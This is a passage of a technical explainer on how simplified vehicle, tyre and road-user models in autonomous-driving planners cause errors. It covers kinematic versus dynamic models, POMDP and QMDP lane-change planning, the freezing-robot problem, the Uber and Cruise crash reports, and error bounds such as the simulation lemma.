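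Longer steps of 0.2 seconds reduced the kinematic model's error to 0.33 metres, close to the dynamic model's 0.31, even though longer steps usually make a calculation less accurate. Kong and colleagues explain that tyre slip makes a real car turn wider than the kinematic model predicts, while the truncation error from longer steps widens the predicted turn. This truncation error comes from treating the car's motion as straight within each step. The two errors partly cancel, so a designer who saw only the improved average could easily overestimate the model's accuracy.

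They then used the kinematic model, with the longer steps, to control the car. In a right turn at up to 6 metres per second, including stops, the car stayed within 0.15 metres of its path. On a wave-shaped path that swung 4 metres to each side every 100 metres, the average deviation was 0.41 metres at 10 metres per second and 1.08 metres at 15. At the higher speed, the car always turned wider than the model predicted.

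The sharpest parts of that wave require a sideways acceleration of about 1.6 m/s² at the lower speed and 3.6 m/s² at the higher one. If the track was dry, with a friction coefficient near 1, both values are below the limit of about 4.9 m/s². So a car can stay within the limit and still miss its path by a metre, which is a lot on a narrow road. Some of the deviation may come from the short horizon, sensor noise and outside disturbances, which Kong and colleagues list alongside model error.

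### Does a dynamic model solve the problem?

A dynamic model can also lack a grip limit. The simplest tyre model is linear, which means doubling the slip angle always doubles the force. In this model, the car in the example can take the turn at 15 metres per second if it steers hard enough. The model would predict more slip than at low speed, but no loss of control.

The Pacejka model, also known as the Magic Formula, has a peak. In its basic form, the force at slip $\alpha$ is

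$$F=D\sin\bigl(C\arctan(B\alpha-E(B\alpha-\arctan B\alpha))\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the greatest force the tyre can produce and $B$, $C$ and $E$ set the shape of the curve. Bou Ghosn, Polack and de La Fortelle (2025), in *Model Validity in Observers*, plot an example with $B=10$, $C=2.2$, $D=2{,}500$ newtons and $E=1$. With slip in radians, the force peaks at a slip angle of about 7 degrees and falls to about 2,300 newtons at 17 degrees. At 8.6 degrees, it is 2,476 newtons. A linear tyre that is equally stiff at small angles would produce 8,250.

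Bou Ghosn and colleagues tested four dynamic models on data from an Audi A6 driven in city traffic and on a test track, at sideways accelerations of up to 1 g (9.81 m/s²). They started each model from the car's true state, predicted the state 0.02 seconds later, compared the prediction with the measurement and reset the model. They did this for 28 drives, about 45 minutes in total. The errors were noticeably larger in drives where sideways acceleration exceeded 0.5 g. The table gives average errors in metres per second.

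| Model | Sideways speed, below 0.5 g | Sideways speed, above 0.5 g | Forward speed, below 0.5 g | Forward speed, above 0.5 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle, linear tyres | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.096 |
| Bicycle, Dugoff tyres | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.040 | 0.061 |
| Bicycle, Pacejka tyres | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Four wheels, Pacejka tyres | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.035 | 0.041 |

(The Dugoff model also limits the force but needs fewer parameters than Pacejka's.)

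The tyre model mattered more than the number of wheels. Changing from linear to Pacejka tyres halved the error in sideways speed in the harder drives, while going from two wheels to four barely changed that error and slightly increased the error in forward speed. Judging by these figures, a designer with time for only one improvement to a bicycle model would gain more from a better tyre model than from adding wheels.

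The errors look small because each covers only a fiftieth of a second. If the linear model's error of 0.038 metres per second always had the same sign, its prediction would be off by 1.9 metres per second after one second of planning. The averages probably also understate the error at the limit, since even the hardest drives include gentle stretches. Bou Ghosn and colleagues did not test the kinematic model, but they cite two earlier limits for the bicycle model with linear tyres, 0.4 g and 0.2 g, so experts disagree by a factor of two about when a standard model is safe to use.

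Planners sometimes also ignore the fact that turning and braking share the same grip, a limit engineers call the friction circle. In the example turn at 9.5 metres per second, a model without the friction circle predicts that the car can stop in 9.2 metres. It needs 11.7, because at first the turn uses most of the grip. *Spatial Envelope MPC* (2025) compares a model that includes the friction circle with two that don't. The simpler models took 7 and 3 milliseconds less to solve but overestimated what the car could do. At 9.5 metres per second, a car travels less than 7 centimetres in 7 milliseconds, so the time saved would not make up for underestimating the stopping distance by 2.5 metres in this turn.

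Simulated tests can hide all these errors if the simulator makes the same simplifications as the planner. Many researchers test their controllers on a simulated bicycle model, and *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds no consensus on how detailed a simulated car should be. In a low-grip road test in *Diffusion-Residual Model Predictive Steering Control for Vehicle Stabilization* (2026), the car left its path in a detailed simulator but not in a simpler one. The simpler model still had seven degrees of freedom, but it underestimated how soon the tyres would reach their limit. The error stayed near zero and then grew sharply, so a controller that waited for it to appear would have reacted too late.

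### When the better model answers too late

*Short-Horizon Position Accuracy of Single-Track Models* (2026) points out that a planner with a more detailed model may have to shorten its horizon or update its plan less often. Suppose a detailed model takes 2.5 times as long to solve, and solving time is proportional to the number of steps. In the time a planner takes to plan 3 seconds ahead with the simple model, it can plan only 1.2 seconds ahead with the detailed one. If the planner predicts motion at constant speed and the car brakes at 5 m/s², the shorter horizon reveals a stationary obstacle in time to stop only at speeds up to 12 m/s, compared with 30 m/s for the longer horizon.

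Zhang, Sprinkle and Sanfelice, in *A Hybrid Model Predictive Controller for Path Planning and Path Following*, studied the effect of longer solving times when the horizon stays the same. They built one controller with a kinematic model and another with a dynamic model and linear tyres. They tested both in CarSim, a commercial simulator with more than 50 degrees of freedom, where each controller had to steer a car past two obstacles to a target. From trial runs, they estimated solving times of 0.02 seconds for the kinematic model and 0.05 seconds for the dynamic one.

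The controller that used only the kinematic model couldn't steer between the obstacles. For a given steering angle, its model predicted a tighter curve than the simulated car drove, so the car headed towards an obstacle it had planned to miss, replanned, and oscillated. The controller that used the dynamic model did better.

Even a perfect model would have some error in this setting because, like the off-road truck, the car moves while the solver is working. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the two sources of error together, in a measure they call uncontrollable divergence. For a model $q$, it is at most about

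$$\|\Gamma_q\|+v\,\Delta t_q\sqrt{1+\left(\frac{\tan\delta}{L}\,v\,\Delta T\right)^2}$$

$\Gamma_q$ is the model error, measured by running the model and CarSim from the same state for $\Delta T=0.1$ seconds at a constant speed and steering angle. $\Delta t_q$ is the expected solving time, and $L$ is the distance between the axles. The square root is close to 1 unless the car is turning quickly, so the second term is roughly the distance the car travels during the solving time.

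At 20 metres per second, the car travels 0.4 metres while planning with the kinematic model and 1.0 metre with the dynamic one. The dynamic model is worth using only if it reduces the model error by more than 0.6 metres. It doesn't on a straight road, where the two models predict almost the same path. At 5 metres per second the extra distance is only 0.15 metres, so a car steering sharply around an obstacle has time to wait for the better model.

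Zhang and colleagues calculated the measure in advance for a range of speeds $v$ and steering angles $\delta$. They found that the curve $v=c/|\delta|$, where $c$ is a constant, separated the region where the kinematic model was better from the one where the dynamic model was better. Their third controller uses the dynamic model when $v|\delta|$ is above $c$ and the kinematic model when it is below. A small margin on each side of the curve stops the controller from switching back and forth.

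The switching controller followed about as good a path as the dynamic one and needed less computing time. The kinematic controller finished 90 percent of its calculations within 0.016 seconds, the switching controller within 0.031 and the dynamic controller within 0.046. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 0.32, 0.62 and 0.92 metres in those times.

The dynamic controller also avoided the obstacles in this experiment, so switching saved time but did not prevent an accident. However, waiting for a more accurate model can do harm. Suppose the car from the earlier braking example is travelling at 25 metres per second on a straight road when an obstacle appears exactly 62.5 metres ahead, which is the car's stopping distance. Both models predict the braking equally well. If the car starts to brake after 0.02 seconds, it hits the obstacle at 2.2 metres per second. If it waits 0.05 seconds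 for the more accurate dynamic model, it hits the obstacle at 3.5 metres per second.

A simpler model isn't always quicker to solve, though. In *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017), a planner with a kinematic model sometimes failed to find a path around obstacles in time. A planner with a simple dynamic model always found one, and it also took curves faster, at close to 1 g. The dynamic model is probably easier to solve because its equations link the controls to the car's future positions more directly. Zhang and colleagues also warn that neither of their models is certain to produce an answer within a fixed time. Their measure uses expected times, so it doesn't account for the occasional very late answer.

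The measure also covers only the next tenth of a second. When the car enters the example turn at 15 metres per second on the wet road, the kinematic model's error after 0.1 seconds is about 3 centimetres in position and 0.04 radians in heading. The car travels 45 centimetres during the extra wait for the dynamic model. By this measure, the agent should use the kinematic model in this turn, even though that model is wrong by about three metres a second later.

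Zhang and colleagues use a separate constraint to rule out large steering angles at high speed, because the car might roll over or otherwise become unsafe. The switching rule therefore never has to choose a model for those conditions, and the experiment, which used one simulated car on one course, doesn't show which model would do better in them. The constraint is sensible for planned driving, but in an emergency a driver may swerve at high speed to avoid a car that has just pulled out. A planner under this constraint has to avoid the collision some other way.

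## Why can a simplified model of other road users make a lane change unsafe?

A planner with a perfect model of its own car can still cause a crash if it mispredicts the cars around it. Other drivers don't follow a known equation, and their actions depend partly on what the planner's car does. Suppose five nearby vehicles can each speed up, hold their speed or slow down at every step. Together they have $3^5=243$ combinations of actions in one step and about 3.5 billion sequences over four steps.

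The simplest way to reduce this number is to assume that every other vehicle keeps its lane and speed, which leaves one future. A planner can also assume that each vehicle follows one of a few fixed behaviours for the whole manoeuvre. With three behaviours and five vehicles, there are 243 futures instead of 3.5 billion. If the planner then treats each driver's intention as known, usually by picking the most likely behaviour, it again considers only one future. Many planners also assume that other drivers don't react, so they predict the same motion for the car behind whether or not their own car pulls out in front of it.

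### One gap, three followers

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second moves into the next lane, 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30. If the follower accelerates at $a$, the gap after $t$ seconds is

$$g(t)=30-5t-\tfrac12at^2$$

At constant speed ($a=0$), the gap after three seconds is 15 metres and is closing at 5 metres per second. The follower can then avoid a collision by braking at about 0.8 m/s², which is barely more than the deceleration from lifting off the accelerator.

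But the driver behind may want to keep the other car out, or may not have seen it. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s², the gap after three seconds is 6 metres and closes at 11 metres per second. To avoid a collision, the follower would then have to brake at $11^2/(2\times6)\approx10.1$ m/s², slightly more than tyres allow on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 1, and the driver would have no time to react. If the follower instead slows at 2 m/s² to make room, the gap after three seconds is 24 metres and growing.

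If drivers were equally likely to accelerate and to slow down, the average gap would be 15 metres, as the constant-speed model predicts. A designer who checked only the model's average error over many lane changes would find that it was zero, as with the planner that merged wet and dry bends.

Replanning corrects the prediction slowly. After one second the real gap is 24 metres instead of the predicted 25, a difference that is easy to overlook. If the planner measures the follower's new speed and again assumes it will stay constant, it now predicts a final gap of 10 metres. A second later it predicts 7. Each prediction is more accurate than the last but still too large, and by then the car may have finished changing lanes.

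### Planning without knowing what others intend

Sensors can measure the follower's position and speed but not the driver's willingness to give way. This makes the problem partially observable, meaning that the agent can't see everything in the state that matters for its decision. Watching for longer doesn't always help. *Interactive Autonomous Navigation with Internal State Inference and Interactivity Estimation* (2023) points out that a conservative and an aggressive driver may have similar predicted paths until the self-driving car approaches the intersection and they have to respond to the car.

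A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds observations to an MDP. $Z(o\mid s,a,s')$ is the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led from $s$ to $s'$. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives the probability of each state, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\sum_{s\in S}Z(o\mid s,a,s')\,T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The policy now has to give an action for every belief, and the planner has to account for how each action would affect the information available later. This is far harder than solving an MDP. Even with a limited horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient exact method for large problems is unlikely to exist.

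QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995, avoids most of the work. The planner solves the ordinary MDP, in which it can see everything, and then averages the results over its belief:

$$\pi_{\text{QMDP}}(b)=\arg\min_{a}\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,Q^*(s,a)$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the cost of taking $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards with full knowledge of the state. QMDP therefore plans as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, whatever the agent does.

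Suppose the follower has a 50 percent chance of giving way. Changing lanes has a penalty of 0 if the follower gives way and 100 if it doesn't. Dropping back behind the follower has a penalty of 10. The car can also edge towards the lane line for a second, which has a penalty of 2 and shows how the follower's driver reacts, or carry on as before for a second, which has a penalty of 1 and reveals nothing.

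| Action | Cost if the driver is known to give way | Cost if the driver is known not to | QMDP's estimate | Real expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lanes now | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Drop back | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edge over and watch | 2 | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Carry on | 1 | 11 | 6 | 8 |

The best action is to edge over. QMDP carries on instead, because it assumes the driver's intention will be known a second later whichever action it takes, and carrying on has a lower penalty. A second later it has no new information, so it makes the same choice again. After ten seconds, the total penalty is as large as it would have been for dropping back, and QMDP still hasn't determined whether it can change lanes.

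QMDP at least accounts for the possibility that the other road user will not give way. If the chance of giving way were 60 percent, a planner that assumed the most likely intention would change lanes at once, with an expected penalty of 40.

### What is it worth to know the other drivers?

*The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer, 2017) tested such planners on a simulated four-lane freeway. A car had to get from the rightmost lane to the leftmost as quickly as possible without making anyone brake hard (slow at more than 4 m/s²). It chose an action every 0.75 seconds.

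The other drivers followed two standard formulas from traffic research. The first, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets a driver's acceleration from the speed $v$, the gap $g$ to the car in front and the closing speed $\Delta v$:

$$\dot v=\bar a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{n}-\left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^2\right],\qquad g^*=g_0+\tau v+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\bar a b}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $\tau$ the desired time gap, $g_0$ the distance kept in a jam, $\bar a$ the maximum acceleration and $b$ the preferred braking rate. The exponent $n$ controls how acceleration tapers off near the desired speed. In the second formula, MOBIL, a driver changes lanes if the gain in acceleration is large enough, with the effect on neighbours weighted by a "politeness" factor. The two formulas give each driver eight hidden traits. The most timid drivers wanted to travel at 27.8 metres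 per second with a two-second gap, and the most aggressive at 38.9 metres per second with a one-second gap.

All the planners used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. The baseline planner modeled every driver with the same average traits. A second planner estimated each driver's traits and treated the most likely estimate as certain. A third, POMCP, planned with the whole range of plausible traits. The fourth was given every driver's exact traits, which provided an approximate upper limit on performance.

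When other drivers' traits varied independently, knowing them helped a lot. At an average of 0.5 hard brakes per trip, a planner that knew the traits reached the left lane 9.0 seconds sooner than the baseline, a 50 percent reduction. At an average trip time of 10 seconds, it caused 0.40 fewer hard brakes, also a 50 percent reduction. No real planner has this knowledge. POMCP achieved roughly half of the improvement, and the planner that treated its most likely estimate of the traits as correct did little better than the baseline.

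The result changed when drivers' traits went together, so that a fast driver was always also an impatient one. Both estimating planners then matched the all-knowing one. Most of the time the simulated drivers travelled near their desired speed, which is easy to infer from watching them. Their response to a car pulling in is hard to infer until it happens, unless it correlates with speed. (POMCP also ran 2,500 search iterations per decision and the other planners 500, so some of its advantage over the second planner may come from the extra search. The 50 percent figures compare two planners with 500 each.)

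Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) later ran a larger study, *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, in which the car had to reach the left lane within 1,000 metres. They counted a trip as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or drove slower than 15 m/s. They ran 5,000 simulations for each planner at each of five weightings of safety against success, with 1,000 search iterations per decision.

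| Planner | Assumption about other drivers' traits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour | Everyone is average | Often reaches the lane, with many unsafe trips |
| Naive MDP | Traits change at random at every step | Can be very safe, but never succeeds in more than 80% of trips |
| Mean state | Each driver's estimated traits are certain | Usually beats the two above, but is still overconfident |
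| QMDP | Traits are uncertain now and known after one step | Better than mean state when traits vary independently |
| POMCPOW | Traits are uncertain, and later observations narrow them down | Matches or beats QMDP |
| All-knowing | Traits are known exactly | Matches or beats all the others |

To estimate a driver's traits, the planner kept up to 5,000 guesses. At each step it used every guess to predict the driver's next speed and lane, gave more weight to the guesses whose predictions came close, and drew a new set using those weights. This process would not help the naive planner, because its model assumes that a driver who has just made room might be aggressive 0.75 seconds later, so a driver's past behavior can't be used to predict what they will do next.

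Compared with the first two planners, POMCPOW typically halved the rate of unsafe trips at the same success rate, or raised the success rate by 50 percent at the same rate of unsafe trips. Its lead over QMDP was smaller and appeared mainly when traits varied independently. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car could complete this task without taking any action that hurt its performance just to gather information. The study therefore doesn't test QMDP on tasks that require such actions, where its shortcut is weakest.

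They also tested the planner with drivers who differed from its assumptions. Performance fell significantly when drivers' real traits varied up to twice as widely as the planner expected, for example when desired time gaps ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds instead of 1 to 2. Performance fell only a little when traits varied less than expected. They recommend that designers assume a wider range of drivers than they think exists.

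No crashes occurred in either study because the planner's car never considered an action that would cause one and the other drivers always braked in time. In the example lane change, the formula makes even the most aggressive driver brake at more than 6 m/s². The simulation would mark this manoeuvre as unsafe, but it includes no drivers who accelerate into the gap. Sunberg and Kochenderfer consider their driver models the main weakness of their work, because other researchers developed the formulas to study traffic flow and the simulated drivers don't have changing intentions.

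### Choosing from a few behaviours

In *MPDM*, Cunningham, Galceran and colleagues (2015) begin with the full POMDP and note that general solvers take hours even on very small problems. To plan fast enough for a real car, their method, multipolicy decision-making, makes two approximations. It assumes that every vehicle, including the planner's own, follows one of a few hand-written policies, such as driving along the lane or changing to the left. It also assumes that the outcome of a set of policies is deterministic, so one simulation per candidate is enough.

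The planner first assigns every other vehicle its most likely policy. For each policy its own car could follow, it then simulates the next ten seconds once, in quarter-second steps. It scores the results for progress, comfort and lane choice, and picks the policy with the best score. It repeats this about once a second. Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of policies and the length of the horizon.

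Unlike a constant-speed model, the simulation includes other drivers' reactions. A car following the lane-driving policy slows down for a vehicle that pulls in ahead, which can make a lane change possible. In a simulated merge, the planner correctly predicted that the next driver would make room, so its car moved into a gap that was still too small. When Cunningham and colleagues switched off the prediction of reactions, the planner's car waited for two more cars to pass.

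However, the planner can't represent a driver whose behaviour isn't on its list of policies. It also ignores uncertainty about which policy each driver is following, so it treats a 60 percent chance of giving way as a certainty. In these experiments, the only policy for other vehicles was to keep their lane and slow for anything in the way. Suppose a planner requires a gap of 20 metres after three seconds in the example lane change. The constant-speed model predicts 15 metres, so the planner rejects the manoeuvre. A model in which the follower slows at 2 m/s² predicts 24 metres, so the planner accepts it, but if the driver accelerates at the same rate instead, the gap will be 6 metres. Modelling reactions improves predictions in most traffic, but with this driver it leads the planner to accept an unsafe lane change.

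Cunningham and colleagues recognise that their planner runs too slowly to respond to sudden changes, so they require each policy to produce a safe action at all times, without waiting for the next choice of policy. This works well for hazards ahead, where the car can brake, but braking increases the danger when a faster car is approaching from behind.

The tests are better evidence that the method is practical than that it is safe. A real car passed a slower, human-driven one in 14 trials on a closed track. The merge was tested only in simulation, where the three other cars used the same policy settings as the planner's predictions, so the planner's model of them was exactly right. On the track, the predictions were slightly wrong from the start because both cars had moved while the computer was working.

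### The planner that never merges

A model that leaves out how other road users react to the car can also make the car too cautious. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot" problem in robots moving through crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) notes that a workable path typically exists in such cases.

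Trautman and Krause argue that a planner can find its whole path through a crowd blocked because it predicts each person separately from the robot, which leaves out the way people make room for one another. The area that a pedestrian might occupy does grow with every second of prediction, but they argue that this uncertainty and how well the planner predicts individual people contribute little to the problem.

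Suppose every gap in a busy lane is like the one in the lane-change example, and there is no uncertainty in the planner's prediction that each driver would hold 30 metres per second if left alone. The planner still predicts a gap of 15 metres, requires 20, and so rejects every gap. More accurate sensors would not help. Even if drivers would slow down for a car that pulled in, the planner would get no evidence of this, because it never pulls in.

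Waiting may be dangerous too. A car that keeps waiting for a gap on a slip road has to stop when the road ends. Accelerating from a standstill at 3 m/s², it takes ten seconds to reach 30 m/s, and traffic already moving at that speed gains 150 metres on it in that time. The car therefore needs a gap of more than 150 metres, even though it refused one of 30 metres while it was moving.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer found a hint of this. With two of their planners, one increase in the penalty for unsafe events led to more unsafe trips, although hard brakes per kilometre fell. They suggest that the car drove more cautiously and stayed on the road longer, so it had more chances to meet events that its model predicted badly.

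A planner that assumes everyone will cooperate no longer freezes, but it again faces the risk of the 6-metre gap. Human drivers often signal, edge over and watch whether the car behind drops back. A planner can do the same only if its model includes both drivers who yield and drivers who don't, and its objective rewards finding out which kind is behind. It also needs enough room to abandon the lane change, which fail-safe trajectories and formal safe-distance rules are meant to secure.

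### Prediction failures on public roads

Simulations can show that a simplified model would cause a bad decision, and official accident records can show that a prediction failed in traffic. Those records seldom include the engineers' reasons for building the model as they did.

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the automated driving system had predicted. The system classified each object it detected, then predicted the object's path from its recent movement and a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. It assigned no goal to an object it classified as unknown, so it treated that object as stationary.

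| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
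| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

Each time the system reclassified the object, it discarded the object's history, so it never accumulated the few seconds of sideways movement that would have shown someone was crossing. It also could not assign other road users the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a path from observed movement, but only for an object it had steadily classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified the woman as one.

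The system still had time to stop the car 2.6 seconds before impact. The car was about 50 metres from the woman, travelling at 20 metres per second, and needed roughly 42 metres to stop within the system's normal braking limits. When the system detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding the collision required braking harder than its limit of 7 m/s². Uber had designed the system to delay its response by one second in such cases, to guard against false alarms, and not to brake at full strength if that would only soften a collision. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour.

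The prediction model was one failure among several. The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the human operator failed to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures and oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during testing.

Nothing in the NTSB's account of the prediction system suggests that Uber left out these details to save computation. Uber also had reason to expect people to cross mid-road. Its test vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people who did this, and their training covered such crossings. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated. After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its classification changed.

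In the second case, a vehicle moved into a self-driving car's lane. In March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the system detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The system inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car began to brake too late.

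The model left out the possibility that the bus had slowed after its front section disappeared from view. It included some detail, representing the bus as two connected parts, but a simpler model that tracked only the visible rear might have done better here, because the rear was slowing down. Adding detail helps only if the planner can keep it up to date. The planner should have given more weight to the rear's observed motion than to its estimate of the hidden front's motion.

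Cruise recalled the software on 300 vehicles. It had already installed an update two days after the collision. Cruise described the circumstances as rare and the incident as anomalous, which suggests that its engineers had not expected them. But on the recall form, Cruise entered "NR" ("not reported") as the cause of the defect and did not mention limits on computing time.

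## Why do small model errors produce large mistakes in dangerous states?

Dropped outcomes, merged states, missing grip and mispredicted drivers all lead to bad choices in the same way. The reduced model overestimates the value of a worse action more than that of the best one, by enough to rank the worse action higher.

Let $a^*$ be the best action in state $s$ and $b$ a worse one. Let $e(a)=Q^*(s,a)-Q'(s,a)$ be the amount by which the reduced model underestimates the cost of action $a$. The planner picks $b$ over $a^*$ if $Q'(s,b)<Q'(s,a^*)$, which is the same as

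$$e(b)-e(a^*)\;>\;Q^*(s,b)-Q^*(s,a^*)$$

The right-hand side is the action gap. At the bend where a slide has a penalty of 100, leaving out the slides gives errors of 10 for going fast and 1 for going slowly. These errors differ by 9, which is more than the gap of 7, so the planner goes fast. In the model that merged wet and dry bends, the errors on a wet bend are 46.55 and 1.90. They differ by 44.65, just above the gap of 44.

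An error that shifts the estimated value of every action by the same amount doesn't change which action the planner picks. For example, a route planner that omits a two-hour ferry crossing from every route to an island will get every arrival time wrong but still pick the best route.

The condition also limits the damage. When the planner picks the wrong action, that choice costs it the action gap, which has to be smaller than the difference between the errors. So a model whose cost estimates are all nearly right can't cause an expensive mistake in a single decision. The errors behind large mistakes are small in another sense, as changes in probability. Suppose the planner drops an outcome with probability $p$. If $d$ is the expected future cost after that outcome and $c$ is the average over the outcomes it keeps, the resulting error is

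$$e(a)=p\,(d-c)$$

If a model leaves out a slide that has probability $p=0.1$ and would end on grass, adding 2 to the cost, its estimate of the expected cost is off by 0.2. If the slide would end in a river and add 10,000, the estimate is off by 1,000. The same error in a probability matters more when the possible next states differ more in cost, and they differ much more in dangerous states.

### How errors add up over many steps

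A plan has many steps, and each can add an error. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits the total. It compares the value of one policy in two models. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor $\gamma$. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference between the models' expected rewards in any state. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest total change in next-state probabilities, counting increases and decreases. Then for every policy $\pi$ and state $s$,

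$$|V^\pi(s)-V'^\pi(s)|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

To derive this, write $R$ and $P$ for the rewards and transition probabilities under the policy in the full model, and $R'$ and $P'$ for those in the reduced model. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

$$V(s)-V'(s)=\bigl[R(s)-R'(s)\bigr]+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bigl[P(s,s')-P'(s,s')\bigr]V(s')+\gamma\sum_{s'}P'(s,s')\bigl[V(s')-V'(s')\bigr]$$

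The first term is at most $\epsilon_R$. The second is at most $\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))$, because all values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$ and, at worst, one model moves a probability of $\epsilon_T/2$ from the best state to the worst one. The third is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest difference between the two models' values in any state. So $D\le\epsilon_R+\gamma\epsilon_T/(2(1-\gamma))+\gamma D$, and solving for $D$ gives the lemma.

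Suppose $\gamma=0.99$, the model's rewards are exact, and the planner leaves out an outcome that has probability 0.1. The remaining outcomes gain the 0.1 that the omitted one loses, so $\epsilon_T=0.2$. The bound on the error is then $0.99\times0.2/(2\times0.01^2)=990$, although no policy can be worth more than 100.

The bound is so loose because the derivation charges for another 10 percent of the probability at every step, and after ten steps it has charged for all of it. Lobel and Parr instead track how much probability the two models still place on the same states. After $t$ steps this is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$, which shrinks but never falls below zero. Their bound is

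$$|V^\pi(s)-V'^\pi(s)|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

Suppose a car earns 1 per step but has a 10 percent chance at each step of crashing, after which it earns nothing. In a reduced model without the crash, the drive is worth 100, but its true value is 9.2. The error is 90.8, and no general bound on the error can be lower.

Lobel and Parr show that the loss from using the reduced model's best policy instead of the truly best one is at most twice the value error. In the example, that limit is about 182, but the largest possible loss is 100, so even the tight bound gives no information. With this discount factor, the doubled bound falls below 100 only if the dropped probability is less than about 1 percent.

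A designer can use such a bound to estimate how much model errors could matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the effect of errors in transition probabilities can grow with the square of the effective horizon, making these errors more serious than errors in rewards. When the bound is small, the resulting error is small for every policy in every state.

The bound doesn't show where a plan will fail, or whether it will fail at all. At the bend, leaving slides out of the model reverses the ranking of the two speeds. If going slowly also had a 0.1 chance of a slide, leaving them out wouldn't reverse the ranking, but the lemma would give the same bound because the largest probability change is 0.2 in both cases.

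*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats a model as unsafe, or "exploitable", if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. When policies can vary continuously, for instance by choosing actions at random with adjustable probabilities, almost every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and models in which all policies are equally good. The result holds even among nearly optimal policies. An exploitable model does not necessarily cause serious mistakes, since the two policies may differ by a trivial amount and the planner may never have to choose between them. But the result does rule out a perfect ranking as a standard for simplified models.

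### Rare outcomes

One explanation for why failures cluster in dangerous states is that simplification removes rare outcomes, and accidents are rare. A model learned from data can be missing them even if no one chose to leave them out. If the chance of a slide is 1 percent per bend, a record of 100 bends has a 37 percent chance of containing no slides.

If missing outcomes are the cause, restoring some of them should improve the plan. This happened on Pineda and Zilberstein's racetrack, where planning for a single exception removed most of the extra cost.

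But this explanation doesn't cover every case. The car that enters a wet turn at 15 metres per second with a kinematic model leaves the curve every time, so the outcome its model omits isn't rare. The model that merged wet and dry bends includes slides at the right average rate. Dropping rare outcomes can also cause failures that aren't dangerous, as it did for FF-Replan in the travel problem.

### Accurate on average

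Designers usually judge a model by its average accuracy, and rare dangerous states contribute little to that average. Suppose a car spends 1 percent of its time in sharp bends. A change to the model that triples its error in the bends but halves it elsewhere still reduces the average error by almost half ($0.99\times0.5+0.01\times3=0.525$). Keeping only the most likely outcome similarly favors common cases over rare ones, because it is the single prediction that is right most often.

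Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In the systems they studied, a neural network learns from recorded data to predict the next state, and a planner uses those predictions to choose actions. The network is trained to predict accurately, on the assumption that accurate predictions will lead to good actions. Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for cartpole, in which a cart balances a pole, and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Models that were more accurate on data from an expert's runs tended to produce higher reward, but accuracy on data from the whole range of states had no clear relationship with reward.

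They also searched for a model that predicted accurately but led to a low reward. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, to minimize the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The reward fell to 98, and accuracy on their test data rose slightly. Because the search was deliberate, it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model, but it does show that measuring accuracy isn't enough to detect one.

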